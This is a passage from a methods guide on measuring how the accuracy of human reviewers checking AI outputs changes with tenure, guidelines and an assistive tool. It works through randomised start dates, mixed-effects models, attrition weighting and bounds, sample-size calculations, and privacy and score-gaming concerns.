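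*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes comparing groups on the same date, which keeps the benefit of randomisation, from comparing a group before and after it starts, which does not, because other things may have changed in the meantime. *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (Basten, Ickstadt and Timmesfeld, 2026) describes a Dutch trial of care for frail older people in which mental health scores rose while more participants received the new care. The care seemed to have a strong effect, but the effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for time.

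The draw matters because managers might otherwise give the earliest dates to the most promising recruits. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, recommend matching or stratifying when there are few units to randomise. The laboratory could rank 40 recruits by their pre-training scores, divide them into ten sets of four, and send one person from each set to each start date. Some recruits will take another job instead of waiting until April, so the laboratory should check whether those who turned up in April had similar pre-training scores to those who started in January.

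Spreading the starts over consecutive months also helps rule out an effect that repeats with every four months of participation. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, shows that a survey can't rule out such an effect if it recruits only at four-month intervals. A laboratory that hired only in January, May and September would have the same problem.

The guideline comparison will fail if reviewers with the new version explain it to everyone else. If reviewers sit together, the laboratory can randomise whole teams instead of individuals, although it will then need more reviewers. Phasing in a change also gives the laboratory a period when the old and new versions run side by side. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its latest survey sample this way, replacing one rotation group a month from April 2025.

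### A model for the results

The laboratory can analyse all the anchor judgements together with a mixed-effects model, which combines effects shared by many people with differences between individuals:

log-odds of a correct judgement = quarter + hiring round + learning + a × score before training + b × tool + c × guideline + reviewer − item difficulty

- Quarter has a separate value for each test date. It covers anything that affects everyone at once, such as a leak of the anchor answers.
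- Hiring round has a value for each batch of recruits. It covers differences between batches that the test before training missed.
- Learning has a value for each band of tenure, such as the first month, months two and three, and months four to six. Bands allow learning to slow down over time.
- The score before training is the recruit's own result, and a is the difference that one extra point on it makes later.
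- Tool is 1 when the AI was on and 0 when it was off, so b is the tool's effect.
- Guideline is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, so c is the effect of the revision.
- Reviewer is how far a person stands above or below what the other terms predict.
- Item difficulty is how hard that anchor item is.

The last two terms are random effects. The model treats the reviewers' values as draws from one bell curve and the items' values as draws from another. It therefore pulls the estimate for a reviewer with only ten judged items towards the average. The other terms are fixed effects, each with its own unknown value.

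Suppose an average new reviewer has an 80% chance of judging an average item correctly, which is log-odds of 1.39. If six months of learning add 0.3 to the log-odds, the chance rises to 84%. If a new guideline adds another 0.2, it rises to 87%. If a new tool then adds 0.4, it rises to 91%.

This model can separate the effects of tenure and date because people in the same hiring round were assigned different starting months by lot. Like the Rasch model, it is best fitted separately to defective and sound items.

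Basten and colleagues tested a simpler model of this type on simulated trials in which 15% of participants left each period, with older people leaving more often. The model had a value for each period and random effects for groups and individuals, and it estimated the treatment's effect without bias even when it didn't include age. But the outcome was a continuous score rather than a right or wrong answer, and none of the simulations had people leave because of an unrecorded change.

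The fitting can also fail. With eight groups of ten people, the software found no stable solution for the period model in about half the simulations. A small laboratory should therefore expect to drop some terms, and should decide in advance which to drop first.

### Correcting for departures

Inverse-probability weighting gives extra weight to stayers who resemble the people who left. Suppose a team of 40 has 20 full-time and 20 part-time reviewers. Six months later, 16 full-timers and 8 part-timers remain. The full-timers have gained six points on average and the part-timers none, so the average gain among the 24 stayers is four points.

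Full-timers had an 80% chance of staying, so each one who remains gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Part-timers had a 40% chance, so each one who remains gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. Each group then counts as 20 people, as it did at the start, and the average gain falls to three points.

This is correct only if, within each group, the people who left would have gained as much as those who stayed. Everyone must also have had some chance of staying, because weighting can't make up for a group whose members all left. If part-timers left because they were getting worse, three points is still too high.

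The weights have to use characteristics related to the outcome. The UK's Labour Force Survey already weighted its answers by age, sex and region. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that adding payroll records to the weighting raised the estimated employment rate for the beginning of 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. In the underlying analysis, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the survey had apparently included too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and too few again afterwards. ONS treats the work as a proof of concept. For a laboratory, the closest equivalent to payroll records is each leaver's recent anchor scores, which probably predict later accuracy better than age or location does.

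Getting more people to take part can also distort a trend. In October 2026 the same UK survey showed an annual rise of 314,000 in the number of employees, while payroll records showed a fall of 92,000, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The statisticians thought improvements to the survey had probably raised its growth figures. A laboratory that persuades reluctant reviewers to take its tests may see a similar false change.

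Bounds require weaker assumptions, but they give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose 32 of 40 reviewers stay and 20 of them improve. If none of the eight leavers would have improved, the share of the original team that improves is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If all eight would have, it is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the team left. This calculation assumes only that each leaver would either have improved or not. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) describes bounds that other researchers derived for yes-or-no survey questions. The width of those bounds also equals the share of people lost.

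Random start dates allow a similar calculation for average scores. Suppose a larger laboratory starts 100 recruits in January and 100 in April, then tests everyone who remains in April. The 80 remaining January recruits average 86% and the 100 April recruits average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The January average is six points higher, but it excludes the 20 recruits who left before the test.

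Nobody knows which 80 of the April recruits would last three months. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 80 average 83.5% and the worst 80 average 76.5%. Three months of work therefore raised the accuracy of people who stay that long by between 2.5 and 9.5 points. The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike when they started, but assumes nothing about why people left.

The range is 0.70 standard deviations wide, the figure Okubo gives for 80% retention. If only ten of the January recruits had left, it would have been about four points wide instead of seven. Testing more people would not narrow the range, so when turnover is high, it may be better to spend money on tracing leavers and paying them to take one last test than on a larger sample.

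### How many reviewers the study needs

Suppose the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, using the usual 5% significance level. If every judgement were independent, the number needed on each date would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much single judgements vary, and 0.05 is the rise the study is meant to detect.

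But judgements by the same person are not independent, because a good reviewer tends to be right on many items. The laboratory therefore has to multiply by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per reviewer − 1) × within-reviewer correlation

If each reviewer judges 50 items and the within-reviewer correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The laboratory then needs about 3,100 judgements per wave, or 62 reviewers. At 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.05 means that reviewers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

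Giving each reviewer more items helps only a little. The laboratory would still need about 50 reviewers with 200 items each, and about 45 with unlimited items, because the average would depend on which reviewers it tested.

These figures assume that the two waves contain different people. If some people take both tests, their lasting strengths and weaknesses cancel out, and the laboratory needs fewer of them. Kasza, Hooper and colleagues (2020), in *Sample size and power calculations for open cohort longitudinal cluster randomized trials*, worked out how turnover enters the calculation for trials in groups such as schools and nursing homes. The correlation between a group's averages on two dates is:

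r = [mρπ + (1 − ρ)τ(1 − χ)] ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two members' scores on the same date. The symbol π measures how well differences between groups persist from one date to the next, and τ does the same for differences between individuals. The churn rate χ is the share of people on one date who are absent on the other, so 1 − χ is the retention rate.

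For a single team with no group differences to consider, ρ is zero and the formula shrinks to r = τ(1 − χ). In the example, 0.05 of the variation between judgements reflects lasting differences between reviewers, and averaging over 50 items reduces the other 0.95 to 0.019. So τ is 0.05 ÷ 0.069, or about 0.72. A before-and-after comparison then needs about 62 × (1 − r) reviewers:

| Share of reviewers present in both waves | Reviewers needed in each wave |
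|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 75% | 28 |
| All | 17 |

High turnover can therefore more than triple the number of people needed. The table assumes everyone improves by the same amount. If individual gains had a standard deviation of five points, a study of a team with no turnover would need about 25 reviewers instead of 17 to draw conclusions about reviewers in general.

*Family-based improvement for health literacy among the Yi nationality (FAMILY) in Liangshan*, the plan for a Chinese health trial, applies the formula by Kasza and colleagues with a retention rate of 60%. The calculation gave eight groups of 50 people, which the researchers raised to 12 groups to allow for non-response. Kasza and colleagues assume that, after accounting for the recorded data, who leaves is unrelated to the missing scores. If the reviewers who leave are those who were about to get worse, a larger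 sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

The parts of the combined design need different numbers of reviewers. Each reviewer works both with and without the tool, so about 17 people, judging 50 items each way, could reveal a five-point effect. Each reviewer has only one version of the guidelines during the trial period, so comparing the versions needs about 62 people in each group. Adjusting for previous test scores would cut this to about 30 per group. A laboratory with 40 reviewers can therefore measure the effect of its tool fairly well, but will detect only large effects of a guideline.

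### What a team of ten can learn

To find out whether its current members have improved, a team of ten can test them twice on matched items. Comparing two sets of people can't reliably detect a five-point change in a team that small. The laboratory pairs items that have the same kind of defect and similar difficulty, such as two invented citations in medical answers. Each reviewer judges one item from each pair now and the other in three months. As in the tests of recruits, half the reviewers judge the two items in the opposite order.

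Suppose each of the ten reviewers judges 90 pairs. Of the 900 pairs, reviewers get the earlier item wrong and the later one right in 105, and do the reverse in 60. The net gain is 45 out of 900, or five percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With matching this close, the study has about a 94% chance of detecting a true five-point rise. Without matching, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the chance about 80%.

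The laboratory can also count how many of the ten reviewers scored higher the second time. If nobody's skill had changed, each reviewer would be equally likely to score higher or lower, ignoring ties, and nine or more would score higher only about 1% of the time.

This result applies to those ten people over those three months. It doesn't show whether the next ten recruits would improve, or whether practice, a new guideline or greater effort caused the gain. It also can't identify which individuals improved, because one person's change has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If three of the ten leave before the second test, the laboratory learns only about the seven who stayed. The laboratory can still switch the tool on and off at random, since comparing each person's results with and without it requires few people.

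### The minimum for teams that can't randomise

A laboratory that can't control start dates or tool access should at least keep these records:

- for every judgement, a code for the reviewer and the item, the date, the answer, the time taken, and the versions of the guideline and tool in use
- each reviewer's start date, score before training, previous experience and weekly number of items
- each reviewer's exit date and reason for leaving
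- the answers to a fixed set of hidden anchor items, repeated every quarter without AI
- a random sample of ordinary outputs from each quarter, with labels from auditors outside the team
- a dated log of changes to training, guidelines, tools, pay and the rules for assigning work

With these records, the laboratory can calculate how much stayers, joiners and leavers each contributed to a change in the average, compare successive cohorts, and rescore old answers if it corrects a label. It still can't fully separate the effect of practice from other changes that affect everyone over time.

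The laboratory can learn more from the log by leaving several weeks between changes. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010) shows how to estimate the effect of a survey redesign from a series of results. The model contains a smooth trend and a variable that switches on at the redesign, and the size of the jump is the estimated effect. A laboratory could analyse a new guideline in the same way if it has scores for enough dates before and after it. The estimate would also include the effect of any other sudden change around that date, such as a new tool introduced in the same week.

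### Cost, privacy and scores that become targets

Testing takes little of the reviewers' time. At four minutes per item, 3,100 judgements take about 207 hours, less than 1% of the hours that 62 full-time reviewers work in a quarter. Experts' time for settling the correct labels will often cost more, but the laboratory can reuse many of the items. If a tool adds six points to accuracy, withholding it for a tenth of the work lowers average accuracy by 0.6 points. The laboratory can avoid most of that loss by running the unassisted sessions on stored items instead of live work.

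Delaying a useful course for half the team is harder to justify. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers shouldn't delay something they know is beneficial just to measure its effect. When the course has to be phased in anyway, for example because there is only one trainer, drawing lots for the order has almost no downside.

Reviewers may reasonably object to a permanent record of their mistakes and their reasons for leaving. The laboratory should tell them that hidden tests exist, store their scores under codes, and give the key that links codes to names to someone who doesn't manage the reviewers. It can publish only group results and delete the key when the study ends. If reviewers can opt out, the laboratory should record how many do, because they may differ from those who take part.

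Some contractors won't release individual records, but the laboratory can still test the same teams each time, even if different people answer. Downey and Kenny calculated the benefit of keeping the same groups in a study that compares changes in treated and untreated groups, with 40 groups of 25 people and a within-group correlation of 0.05. Choosing new groups for the second survey made the variance of the estimated effect 2.3 times as large. But testing the same teams without individual records can't distinguish learning from changes in membership.

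Scores become less informative once someone's pay or job depends on them. Reviewers will look for the hidden items, and managers may move their best people onto the tested work or schedule a refresher course just before each test. The laboratory should therefore use one set of items for decisions about individuals and another for the study, and withhold individual study scores from managers. It should also choose the study items and write the analysis plan before the first test. Ideally, someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result would keep the items and the plan.
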